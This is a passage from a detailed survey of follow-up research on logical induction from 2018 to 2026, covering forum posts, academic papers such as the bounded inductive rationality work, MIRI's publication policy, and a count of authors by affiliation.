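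The method is optimistic, since it always acts on the most promising theory that it has not yet ruled out. The agent eventually rules out the bad theories if the list is finite, but it may keep being disappointed forever if the list is infinite. In Diffractor's example, a button gives an electric shock, and the list includes a theory that the shocks end after the first press, another that they end after the second, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, some surviving theory predicts that the next press will be pleasant. The method also treats every choice separately, and it does not solve counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which it pays to be the kind of agent that hands over money after losing a coin toss. That puzzle is similar to Garrabrant's second obstacle.

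The inventors had dropped the method because of an argument about the game of chicken. They thought that two such agents would both drive straight ahead, each expecting the other to swerve. Diffractor traced this conclusion to the use of one symbol for two different agents, and argued that drivers who kept crashing would discard any theory that predicted the other would swerve. One of the inventors disagreed in the comments, citing a theory, or "embedder", in which the opponent reacts to whatever strategy is plugged in. This embedder correctly predicts that the agent itself will crash, so the agent doesn't discard it, but it also predicts that the opponent would swerve for a driver who never swerves. They eventually agreed that a continuity condition in the original paper excludes this embedder, so whether the agents crash may depend on whether they are allowed to consider such theories.

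Diffractor had a stronger objection to a theorem in the original paper. According to the theorem, the method's strategy does at least as well as every strategy on its list. The proof assumes that a mixture of two strategies with equal payoffs must have the same payoff. Suppose a player scores 1 for making the same move as an opponent who always uses the player's own probabilities. Always playing left scores 1, and so does always playing right, but a player who tosses a coin matches the opponent only half the time. The inventor accepted that the proof was wrong and thought a different one might work.

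Diffractor offered a replacement conjecture, limited to environments in which the agent never wishes that it had been optimizing for some other world. The restriction excludes rigged games, such as one where a predictor works out which of two boxes the agent will choose and puts $1,000 in the other. One attempted proof and two attempted disproofs failed. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a follow-up four weeks later, contains a proof that needs extra conditions.

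### An inductor defined in terms of itself

Diffractor's second post, *Bounded Oracle Induction* (2018), rebuilds logical induction from a bounded reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The program may itself consult the oracle, which would normally lead to paradox. The oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$.

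The new inductor produces a string of bits, which can be read as answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. The bits are random with probability 1 in 16 on the first day, and this probability halves each day. Otherwise, the inductor picks a program and a budget at random and runs the program to get a condition that the true string should satisfy. It then draws a string from its own distribution, restricted to strings that meet the condition. If the program runs too long, outputs an impossible condition or may have exceeded its budget, the inductor draws from its unrestricted distribution instead. This definition is circular because it refers to the inductor's own distribution, but the oracle guarantees that a consistent solution exists.

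In this version, a trader and the market each spread one dollar over the possible strings, and traders no longer buy shares. If the true string is $x$, the trader receives $T(x)/P(x)$, where $T(x)$ and $P(x)$ are the amounts that the trader and the market put on $x$. Suppose the market gives a statement a probability of 25 percent, and a trader spreads its dollar over only the strings in which the statement is true, in the same proportions as the market. The trader gets back 4 dollars if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, which is the same result as spending the dollar on four shares at 25 cents each.

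Translating trades from the original theory into the new game is harder, because a trade has an equivalent there only if it cannot lose more than a dollar that day in the worst case. Nearly all the traders in the preprint's proofs meet this condition, but Diffractor found two that would need adapting and conjectured that suitable replacements exist. If they do, the new inductors have all the good properties of the old ones. Diffractor also conjectured that an efficient trader of each kind can exploit an inductor of the other kind. The post counts as an extension under any reasonable coding rule, and it has no comments.

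Demski also used a bounded reflective oracle to compare HCH with logical induction in *Relating HCH and Logical Induction*, dated 16 June 2020 on GreaterWrong. HCH is a thought experiment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who have copies to help them too. Its definition is circular because the person consults the system they belong to, much as a trader in a logical inductor consults the market it trades in. A bounded reflective oracle can make sense of both. One important difference is that HCH relies on a single kind of trusted adviser, while a logical inductor draws on every efficient program and gives more influence to those that have made money.

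Demski was on MIRI's staff. Diffractor's affiliation is less certain because the posts carry only a pseudonym, generally taken to be Alex Appel's. CHAI (2018) lists Appel among MIRI's participants at a workshop for research interns in August 2018, a month before Diffractor's first post. If Diffractor is Appel, Diffractor was at least an affiliate. The same list includes Alex Mennen, who had shown in a 2017 post how an inductor could learn from a sensor. This report classifies people by their position when the work appeared, so he still counts as an outsider for that post, but his June 2018 post on logical uncertainty is a borderline case.

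### Every inductor is a market

The preprint shows that one can make a logical inductor by simulating a market that contains every efficiently computable trader. John Wentworth (2019) argued the converse in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*: for any logical inductor, there is a market of traders with exactly the same prices. He compared this with the decision theory theorems showing that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions acts as if they were maximizing expected utility.

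His proof begins with a single trader. Let $T(P)$ be the portfolio that the trader wants at prices $P$. In a market without an outside dealer, every purchase needs a seller, so the rest of the market must hold the opposite portfolio:

$$M(P) = -T(P)$$

A second trader who always follows this rule balances the first at any prices, even foolish ones. The second trader's budget rules out the foolish prices, because if the first trader can win without limit, the second must eventually go broke and stop trading. If the prices are unexploitable, the first trader (restricted to a finite budget of its own) can win only a limited amount, say 50 dollars, and the second needs only a little more than that to keep trading forever. To cover all efficient traders, Wentworth added up their portfolios and gave a single balancing trader the opposite of the total.

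This last step needs more care than Wentworth gave it. He required the traders' budgets to have a finite total, which limits their combined losses but not their combined winnings. If the first trader can win 2 dollars, the second 4, the third 8 and so on, and their weights in the market are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each adds a possible dollar. The total then has no limit. Giving smaller weights to the traders who could win most fixes this, and the theorem survives because Wentworth had left the choice of budgets open. But there may be no way to compute the right weights, in which case the market exists but no one can write it as a program.

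A reader pointed out another difference from the preprint, where a market maker sets the prices and takes the other side of every trade, so the traders don't have to balance each other. The reader also suggested that Wentworth's balancing trader might be unnecessary, because the market already includes, for every efficient trader, another efficient trader that makes exactly the opposite trades.

Wentworth wanted to use the theorem for more than describing inductors. He thought that many conditions of the form "nobody can exploit this agent" would imply a market of subagents if the assumptions were relaxed slightly. Economists usually take such conditions to imply a single utility function. Others revived market-based models of agents in the 2020s.

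Wentworth's affiliation is uncertain. MIRI ran a summer fellows programme from 9 to 24 August 2019. He published his post on 22 August, and a roundup of an "AI Alignment Writing Day" later that month links to it, so he may well have written it at the programme. Attending would not make him staff, and whether it would make him an affiliate depends on whether a place on the programme counts as funding. Without proof that he attended, it is safer to call him an outsider.

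### Demski's case against strict Bayesian updating

In *Radical Probabilism*, posted on 18 August 2020, Demski agrees with strict Bayesians that a person's beliefs should obey the laws of probability. He rejects their claim that beliefs should change only when the person learns some fact $E$ for certain, with the new probability of any hypothesis $H$ equal to its old probability given $E$. He takes the name and much of the argument from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

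He begins with evidence that nobody can state as a certain fact. Jeffrey's standard example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose that after a glance someone is 70 percent sure that the cloth is green, and that they think it will sell tomorrow with probability 0.4 if it is green and 0.8 if it isn't. They have not learned that it is green, so the strict rule has nothing to work with. Jeffrey's more general rule weights each case by its new probability:

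$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_i P(H \mid E_i)\, P_{\text{new}}(E_i)$$

The new probability of a sale is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.52. A strict Bayesian can reply that the person should update on the exact visual experience, which they are certain they had. Jeffrey answered that people generally cannot put such an experience into words, let alone assign it a probability beforehand.

Logical uncertainty makes the difficulty worse. A mathematician who thinks for an hour may change their opinion of a conjecture without observing anything. An ideal Bayesian would have had the right answer from the start, so Bayes' rule does not describe this change.

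The best-known defence of the strict rule is a betting argument. Suppose a woman gives a medical test an even chance of coming back positive, and thinks a positive result would make a certain diagnosis 60 percent likely. But she plans to give the diagnosis only a 50 percent chance if the test is positive. A bookmaker who knows her plan charges her 60 cents for a bet that pays one dollar if the diagnosis is correct, with a refund if the test is negative. If the test is positive, he buys the bet back for 50 cents. She loses 10 cents if the test is positive and nothing if it is negative. By adding a side bet on the test at even odds, he can make her lose 5 cents either way.

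To be sure of a profit, the bookmaker needs to know in advance which way she will depart from the rule. If she were going to end up at 70 percent, the same trades would earn her money. When nobody can predict the departures, the argument supports only a weaker requirement, that her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. She may change her mind for any reason, or for none she can state, as long as she doesn't foresee the direction.

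Logical inductors show that a reasoner can update like this and still meet a demanding standard. Their prices come from trading, not Bayes' rule, yet the preprint's self-trust theorems show that they come to treat their own later prices as reliable. This is probably the strongest part of Demski's case, since critics of a strict rule often have no definite alternative. But the logical induction criterion gives much less guidance than Bayes' rule, which determines exactly what a person should believe tomorrow. The criterion allows almost any belief tomorrow and forbids only errors that an efficient bettor could exploit forever.

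### Explanations for a wider audience

On 4 October 2018 Parth Athley posted a link on Less Wrong to a Computerphile video about the preprint. Computerphile is a popular YouTube channel about computer science. The video adds no mathematics, but it introduced the theory to people who would not have read either forum.

The fullest written introduction of the period is Mark Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction*, from June 2021. Xu wrote for readers without much mathematical training and cited the relevant section of the preprint for each topic so that they could go on to the proofs. He also compared the theory with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting observations by weighing every possible program. One reader objected to his contrast between the two and asked him to mention defensive forecasting as a forerunner. Another found a mistake in his explanation of why an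 inductor never becomes completely certain of something it cannot prove.

The scores and comment totals on the GreaterWrong list roughly show what the larger audience wanted, though they include votes and comments from later years.

| Post | Author | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asymptotic Decision Theory* | Diffractor | September 2018 | 39 | 14 |
| Link to the Computerphile video | Athley | October 2018 | 44 | 2 |
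| *Bounded Oracle Induction* | Diffractor | November 2018 | 25 | 0 |
| *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* | Wentworth | August 2019 | 78 | 3 |
| *Relating HCH and Logical Induction* | Demski | June 2020 | 50 | 4 |
| *Radical Probabilism* | Demski | August 2020 | 190 | 49 |
| *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* | Xu | June 2021 | 152 | 20 |

Even the lowest-scoring post here, which changed the definition of an inductor, scored much higher than Kosoy's and Mennen's 2017 posts, but it drew no discussion. Most of the new attention went to posts on philosophy and explanation. Cross-posting brought in many more readers, but apparently few of them wanted to check a construction.

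### What MIRI stopped publishing

On 22 November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". New results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular benefit to safety. Several members of staff helped write the announcement.

He worried mainly that work meant to clarify how to build safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He would have widely published anything like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and makes computing more reliable without making it faster. But nobody could tell in advance whether a new idea would be like that or like probability theory, which turned out to be central to the development of machine learning, so he preferred to wait before publishing. He also reported that MIRI's researchers thought more freely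 in closed meetings, where they didn't have to judge an idea's risks while they were still working it out.

Soares used logical induction in the announcement mainly as an example of work that few people outside MIRI had any use for. He wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using it and were not supposed to, because its purpose was to make its authors less confused. He complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose message was that its authors were now a little less confused about something. The lack of a venue helps explain why MIRI's researchers mostly wrote forum posts, whatever they thought of the risks of publishing. Soares also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

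Soares expected the limits on publication to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money, and get useful criticism from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and it would collaborate less with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. Several of these drawbacks would also reduce the number of follow-ups by other people, since they could not extend theorems they had not seen.

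Public work on logical induction continued under the policy. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the policy and also listed new forum posts, including the follow-up on asymptotic decision theory. *Bounded Oracle Induction* appeared two days later. In its fundraising appeal that month, MIRI linked to Diffractor's first post among examples of recent public work, and called these results relatively small compared with two forthcoming papers.

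MIRI's limits on publication can make it look as if interest in logical induction fell. If MIRI's staff produced 12 results and outsiders produced 8, a complete count would show 20 results and a staff share of 60 percent. If MIRI released only 3 of its 12, the count would show 11 results and a staff share of 27 percent, although the amount of research was the same. A fall in the numbers after November 2018 is therefore weak evidence about how much work people were doing. Because the policy lowers the staff share of published results, a high share is stronger evidence that MIRI dominated the subject than it would be otherwise.

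Results can go missing without a policy of secrecy. A discussion under Xu's guide began with a theorem, which a reader attributed to Diffractor, that a reasoner who uses a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day is not a logical inductor, though one might expect such a reasoner to be the best of all. A trader can exploit this reasoner by betting a dollar on a long series of independent sentences that no proof ever settles. Each day the trader looks up yesterday's prices, which are the same as today's, and moves the whole stake to the less likely answer for the next sentence. The trader can never lose more than the dollar. In the possible world where all those answers are correct, the stake at least doubles every day, and since no proof ever rules that world out, the criterion counts this as exploitation.

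The reader found the result troubling. A commenter who had worked on the question replied that it was puzzling but far from damning, and mentioned "weak logical induction", a looser, unpublished criterion that permits unchanging prices. If a method that takes in proved sentences and puts out prices satisfies the weak criterion whatever process supplies the proofs, it also satisfies the original one. The looser criterion therefore adds only reasoners made to suit one particular source of proofs, which in effect have the answers built in. The commenter credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the work of finding the proof of this theorem, and warned that it might have needed further technical assumptions.

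Another reader asked for a write-up. The commenter agreed that one was needed but had many other things to write up first, and said the idea needed a better name because people had already used this one for several different things. When asked again later, the commenter said it was still not written. Nothing in the exchange suggests that MIRI was withholding the theorem. A count that requires a written proof must exclude it, so Eisenstat gets no credit for the theorem in such a count.

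## 2022 to 2026: academic papers and the work that continued after MIRI changed course

In January 2024 MIRI announced that during 2023 it had shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication. It had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until researchers understood such systems much better. Technical research continued as a lower priority. Soares, who co-wrote the preprint, was MIRI's president by 2025, when he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

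Between 2022 and 2026, a few academics applied logical induction's betting method to new problems. New theorems about the original inductors are harder to find from this period.

The change also makes the earlier authors harder to classify. Demski gave MIRI as his affiliation on a July 2023 paper, which is good evidence of his affiliation that month but not when he wrote his November 2025 posts. Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Kosoy and Diffractor did not write any of the academic papers described below, so those papers don't list their later affiliations. Neither an author's past work at MIRI nor MIRI's change of course is enough to establish whether that author was still on staff after January 2024, so "unknown" is the right entry without a dated record.

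### An agent that tests promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, is the most developed of the academic papers. It came out at TARK in July 2023, six years after the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer were computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. The refereed paper starts from the first of Garrabrant's two obstacles, the trouble with untaken actions, and cites his 2017 post on the old IAFF for it.

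Their remedy is to make no claims about what reward untaken actions would have brought. On each round, the agent picks from a finite list of options, states an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Competing "hypotheses" play the role that traders have in an inductor, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward.

A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) has to meet two conditions. The first is that its estimates $\alpha^e_t$ must not exceed its actual rewards $r_t$ on average in the long run:

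$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\alpha^e_t - r_t\right) \le 0$$

The second concerns any hypothesis that goes on promising more than the agent's estimate. The agent may reject it forever only with good reason. It has to test the hypothesis by taking the recommended option on some set of rounds $M$, and the rewards must fall short of the promises $h^e_t$ by an amount that grows without limit:

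$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} \left(r_t - h^e_t\right) \to -\infty$$

(Strictly, $T$ runs only over the rounds on which the agent rejects the hypothesis.)

These conditions solve the original 5-and-10 problem. Suppose a BRIA always took the 5 dollars (a reward of 0.5), as Garrabrant's agent could, and estimated 0.5. The hypothesis "take the 10 and expect 1" would have a higher estimate on every round, so the agent would have to test it by taking the 10 infinitely often. Each test gives a reward of exactly 1, so the running total stays at zero and the agent can't reject the hypothesis. It must then raise its own estimate to 1 on all but finitely many rounds. Because it must not overestimate, it also has to earn 1 on average, which requires taking the 10 almost every time.

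The example for logical uncertainty is a choice between a sure payment and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. On round $t$ the bet is on digit number $2^t$, so calculating the digit soon becomes impractical. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises that amount. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, tests of the second hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, and its running total rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent has to match both promises, and also promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. It can earn that much only by betting when the sure payment is below 1/2 and declining when it is above. The agent therefore comes to treat the digit as a fair coin without assigning it a probability.

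Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or as much as it can afford. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays the bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. To let it bid again, the agent pays every hypothesis a small allowance each round, for example $1/(n i^2)$ to hypothesis number $i$ on round $n$. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but all the hypotheses together receive only about 12.3 in allowances over the first 1,000 rounds. They cannot spend more than they have received in allowances and rewards, so over those rounds the agent overestimates by at most about 0.012 on average, and this limit keeps falling in later rounds.

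If the hypotheses need computing time of order $g(t)$, a BRIA needs only that time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. A second theorem shows that some such factor is unavoidable except in trivial cases. This compares well with the logical induction algorithm, which is described as inefficient in the 2017 paper, but a BRIA also does less. Its estimates need not fit together as probabilities, and the BRIA paper leaves open whether a stronger criterion could make them do so.

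### Where the guarantee stops

The paper's hardest case for an all-knowing reasoner is a choice between two options. The first gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program picks the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and therefore prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to take the first option on nearly every round.

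This behaviour fails the usual standard in the theory of learning from expert advice, which is low regret, meaning that the agent should do nearly as well as its best adviser would have done. An agent that always takes the sure 1/2 has high regret, since the other option would have given a reward of 1 each time. It can lower its regret only by randomizing in a way that its environment cannot predict. The paper describes it as implausible that rationality should *require* randomizing, and adds that low regret can force an agent to minimize the rewards it actually gets.

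They also report that BRIAs learn to turn down the smaller gain in Newcomb's problem, but this depends on the kind of predictor. The theorem behind the claim guarantees an average reward of at least $L$ if some easily identified option pays at least $L$ *whenever* the agent takes it, including during tests. In Garrabrant's modified 5-and-10 problem, where the predictor cannot foresee experiments, the theorem guarantees no more than his exploring agent earned. His second obstacle also remains, because a BRIA aims only for the highest reward in the current round.

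The last main theorem is about games between two BRIAs. It shows that they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both of them more than they could secure alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets nothing. Either player can secure 1/3 by defecting, so the patterns the theorem covers include steady cooperation. Garrabrant, by contrast, expected exploring agents to defect. But the theorem only shows that some pair of BRIAs behaves this way, and another pair might defect on 99 rounds in 100.

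The authors describe their theory as partly inspired by logical inductors, and they conjecture that one could construct BRIAs from inductors that make some pseudo-random choices. They prove nothing about inductors themselves. "Application" seems the safer label for the paper, because its subject is decision theory and it leaves the original inductors unchanged. One could also call it an extension, because it changes the criterion from prices to choices.

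### Betting on sentences that no one can settle

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh, computer scientists at the University of Warwick, changed what the traders buy and sell. In their preprint *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (23 February 2024), they call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and offer an alternative to it.

They object that an inductor taksome formal theory as given and cannot explain why anyone should trust it. They would like the explanation to be that formal theories make a lot of money on the market. They also object that the inductor ignores the structure of statements about "all" or "some" numbers. This second objection is only partly fair. If a theorem prover shows that $P(3)$ implies "some number satisfies $P$", the inductor's prices will come to respect the implication. But the inductor lacks the step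 from each individual case to the general claim. Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove, for each number $n$, that no proof of length $n$ leads to a contradiction, and an inductor's price for each of these statements goes to 1. The price of "PA is consistent", which covers all $n$ at once, stays below 1 because PA cannot prove it.

A market in such general claims needs a rule for when to pay. An obvious rule, checking the claim on day $t$ for all numbers up to $t$, can misprice a claim forever. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but the shortened claim is true every day because $t$ is at least as large as every number up to $t$. The market would therefore always price the false statement at 1. The paper proves that no computable payment rule can work for every sentence once the sentences are complicated enough (four alternating layers of "some" and "all" suffice).

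Their solution is to sell the right to play a game adapted from one by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier defends the sentence and a Falsifier attacks it. If the sentence is "there is an $x$ such that $P(x,y)$ holds for every $y$", the Verifier first names a finite set of values for $x$, say 3 and 8. The Falsifier then answers with a finite set of values for $y$. A finite calculation then decides the winner, who gets a dollar. A share in the sentence is a right to play the Verifier, and its price is how much programs will pay for that right.

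According to the paper, the market provably has three properties. No program trading on it can make unlimited money without risking unlimited losses, every price converges, and the price of a sentence goes to 1 if the Verifier has a computable winning strategy for it. "PA is consistent" is such a sentence if PA really is consistent, because the Verifier only has to wait while the Falsifier looks for a contradiction. In that case, the new market should become certain that PA is consistent, while an inductor working from PA stays uncertain.

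The proof of this last property looks incomplete. In it, a trader buys the sentence whenever its price is low and then wins the games. But the definitions let a player pass to get more time to compute, so a Falsifier with no contradiction to offer could pass forever. The buyer would then hold a winning position that never pays out, and this paper defines exploitation as gaining unlimited *cash*. Logical induction avoids this problem because it values a trader's shares by what they could still be worth in any world not yet ruled out. A rule against stalling might repair the proof.

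The paper also acknowledges that the theorem does not cover true sentences for which no program could play the Verifier's winning strategy. The prices of these sentences still converge, but the limiting prices as a whole are not an ordinary probability distribution.

The paper gives a Warwick address and shows no sign of a tie to MIRI, so both authors appear to be outsiders. It has a stronger claim to be an extension of logical induction than the BRIA paper does, because it keeps prices on sentences, efficient programs as traders and a ban on exploitation, but changes the asset. The preprint names no journal or conference.

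### Estimates from arguments

In 2016 Yuan hoped logical induction would eventually explain how number theorists make informal guesses about primes. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied those guesses in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. All three listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as their affiliation. Christiano had earlier proposed HCH, and Xu had written the 2021 introductory guide.

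Their main example is the estimate for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Without knowing how the primality of $x$ relates to that of $x+2$, one can provisionally treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives $1/(\ln N)^2$. This predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. That count is surprising but well within the range of chance.

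Overlooking a reason can cause a more serious kind of error. The same method would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one of the two numbers must be even. For twin primes, the known corrections instead raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The authors sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the problems, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

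They ask for a "heuristic estimator", an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It should meet six requirements, including that estimates add up properly, that irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate and that unrelated quantities are treated as independent. They know of no estimator that meets all six. For example, estimates don't add up properly if the estimator takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. The four products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ always add up to 1, but the midpoint rule estimates each of them at 1/2, for a total of 2.

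*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which builds on the 2022 paper, compares ARC's approach with logical induction. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have predicted well so far, so its confidence in a conjecture depends on their record. ARC's estimator is meant to base its confidence on the argument itself. Corfield had complained in 2016 that logical induction did not capture *why* mathematicians come to trust a conjecture, and ARC's problem is closer to what he wanted. ARC's research is related to logical induction but neither extends nor applies it, so the 2022 paper is not a follow-up, even though one of its authors had explained the theory the year before.

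### Forum work from 2022 onwards

A March 2026 copy of GreaterWrong's list of posts tagged "Logical Induction" has 14 entries dated 2022 or later. That number overstates how active the subject is, because eight of the posts have six points or fewer, and one of those eight is about the economy. The most popular of the 14 is Alex Flint's *Logical induction for software engineers* (December 2022), an exposition with 163 points, slightly more than Xu's guide.

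Demski's *Market Logic I* and *Market Logic II* appeared on 22 and 23 November 2025, almost two years after MIRI's announcement. They have 36 and 24 points and five comments in total, far fewer than *Radical Probabilism* drew. The list omits *UDT1.01: Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* from 2024. Its title refers to both logical inductors and updateless decision theory, which Garrabrant had been unable to combine in 2017.

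Another line of work on Less Wrong, which began in the MATS research programme with Richard Ngo as mentor, builds partly on introspection, an inductor's ability to learn to predict its own beliefs. Suppose a predictor is connected to a motor that carries out some of its beliefs. If it is accurate, it will learn that some statements come true whenever it believes them. The proposal calls these statements its actions. Its goals are the statements that it considers likely and that depend on its actions. The hope is to develop a version of game theory that derives actions and payoffs from the players' beliefs, so the theorist doesn't have to supply them. An awkward consequence is that if choosing is just being uncertain about where one's own reasoning will lead, an inductor gradually loses its power to choose, because its beliefs settle down in the limit.

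The other feature is the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. Any order works, but earlier traders have more influence on prices. The proposal treats this order as an inductive bias, and the bias as something like a character or a set of preferences. On this reading, an agent that always takes the 5 prefers the 5. One might object that a habit based on a false belief is not a preference. The proposal's answer is that if the habit caused prediction errors, some wealthy trader would be pushing the agent towards the 10. That doesn't help in Garrabrant's example, because the void bets keep the false belief from ever causing such an error.

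The same work also criticizes the criterion as too strong. In the long run, an inductor has to know the $n$th binary digit of π by about day $n$, whereas a sensible reasoner would say 50 percent until it had a reason to calculate the digit. This is consistent with the preprint's example of 10 percent for each value of a decimal digit, because that example is about digits too remote for any efficient trader to compute. One suggested remedy is to protect the reasoner only against *simple* traders. This extension is only a plan so far, because the work does not prove that a useful inductor of that kind exists.

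### Language models and inductive logic in 2026

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, September 2026), a preprint that names no institution, uses the idea of a limited trader in a test for language models. It proposes that a model understands a set of words to the extent that no trader can profit from its answers to logically related questions. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.70 and its negation 0.45, a trader can sell one share in each for a total of 1.15 and will have to pay out only 1. Unlike the traders a logical inductor faces, these traders can combine only a limited number of related claims, and they look for an immediate, guaranteed profit.

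One result is that a model that imitates its training text perfectly can be exploitable. Suppose one author asserts a claim and another, with a different style, denies it. A model that imitates both exactly might give the claim 0.7 when the question is in the first author's style and 0.3 when it is in the second's. A trader can buy at 0.3, sell at 0.7 and gain 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. The paper also gives 0.4 as the model's exploitability score, but its own limit of one share in total would halve that. In experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training against the trader greatly reduced the profits from negated claims, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers until the training also rewarded calibration. In the largest model, low exploitability often went with near-total confidence,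 which is a poor sign of understanding. The work uses the intuition behind logical induction but has no new theorem about inductors.

The same month, *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, included a brief exposition of inductors as one way for an agent to treat statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

Philosophers have also worked on a closely related question, whether a fixed assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic can be computable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, trace it to Hilary Putnam, who wanted an inductive logic rich enough for science and usable by a machine. They show that the probabilities can't be computable in a well-known framework from 1982, which gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. A formula of arithmetic that defined those probabilities would also define arithmetical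 truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists. When they weaken the framework in the most natural way, a formula can define the probabilities, but still no program can compute them. The same is true of a logical inductor's limiting prices. Its prices on any given day are computable, which is possible only because they can change the next day.

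## Who wrote the follow-ups: a count by affiliation, venue and year

Readers of Less Wrong can tag posts "Logical Induction", and the tagged posts are the closest thing to a ready-made list of follow-ups. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading Less Wrong, lists them with their authors, dates, scores and reading times. A copy of the list from 18 March 2026 has 38 entries, or 36 without the two from 2012 and 2015 that predate the preprint.

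Judging by their titles, eight of the 36 posts have nothing to do with the theory. One explains why the economy of 2026 isn't like that of 2008, another is called *Gödel Refute*, and a third treats morality as a Nash equilibrium. The eight have a combined score of minus 7, but a score cutoff would not separate them from the rest, because Kosoy's measure-theoretic post has 6 points, the same as the highest-scoring of the eight, and Mennen's post on sensors has 4. Excluding the eight leaves 28 posts by 11 authors.

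Demski's name is on seven of the 28 follow-ups and Garrabrant's is on five, together 43 percent. The count covers nine years, and neither was at MIRI for all of them.

### Who was at MIRI, and when

Garrabrant's five tagged posts are all MIRI staff work, since they date from 2016 to 2020. According to MIRI (2024), its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had come to doubt that its kind of research would produce significant results in time.

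Demski and Garrabrant both gave MIRI as their affiliation in *Embedded Agency* (2019), the formal version of their illustrated sequence. Two of Demski's posts are from 2018, and counting them as staff work assumes that he had already joined MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, so his two *Market Logic* posts of November 2025 are not staff work. Judged only by his position at the time, he would count as an outsider for those posts, but he had worked at MIRI for years, so the tables below treat "former staff" separately.

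MIRI's staff pages are a poor way to check these affiliations. A December 2024 copy of its *Our Team* page still listed Garrabrant and Demski as full-time research staff, five months after they had left. A May 2026 copy of its *Team* page omits Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy but includes Eisenstat.

The older page lists Kosoy under "research associates", apart from the full-time staff. The AI safety podcast AXRP introduced her with the same title in March 2021 and April 2022, and MATS's *Agent Foundations* still used it in 2024. None of these records is as early as her January 2017 post, but she thanked MIRI for its support in a paper four months after that post. "Affiliate" fits all the evidence.

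It is fairly certain that Diffractor is Alex Appel, because *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents as joint work by Diffractor and Kosoy a theory that AXRP credits to Kosoy and Appel. Appel's affiliation in autumn 2018 is less certain. MIRI (2018) ran a research internship with six interns from June to August that year, and expected one more in the autumn. Diffractor's posts came out in late September and late November, after the August workshop that links Appel to MIRI, so counting them as affiliate work assumes that Appel was still connected to MIRI.

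Two of the 28 entries show no author, probably because GreaterWrong drops joint bylines. Its list for the "Agent Foundations" tag also shows no author for the full text of *Embedded Agency*, while Less Wrong's version names both authors. One of the two entries is a talk Demski gave over Zoom in June 2020 and Ben Pace transcribed. Both names appear in the text, and the entry belongs with the staff posts. The other, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), announces a paper whose first author is Diffractor and whose second is almost certainly Kosoy. No dated record shows whether either had a tie to MIRI in April 2025.

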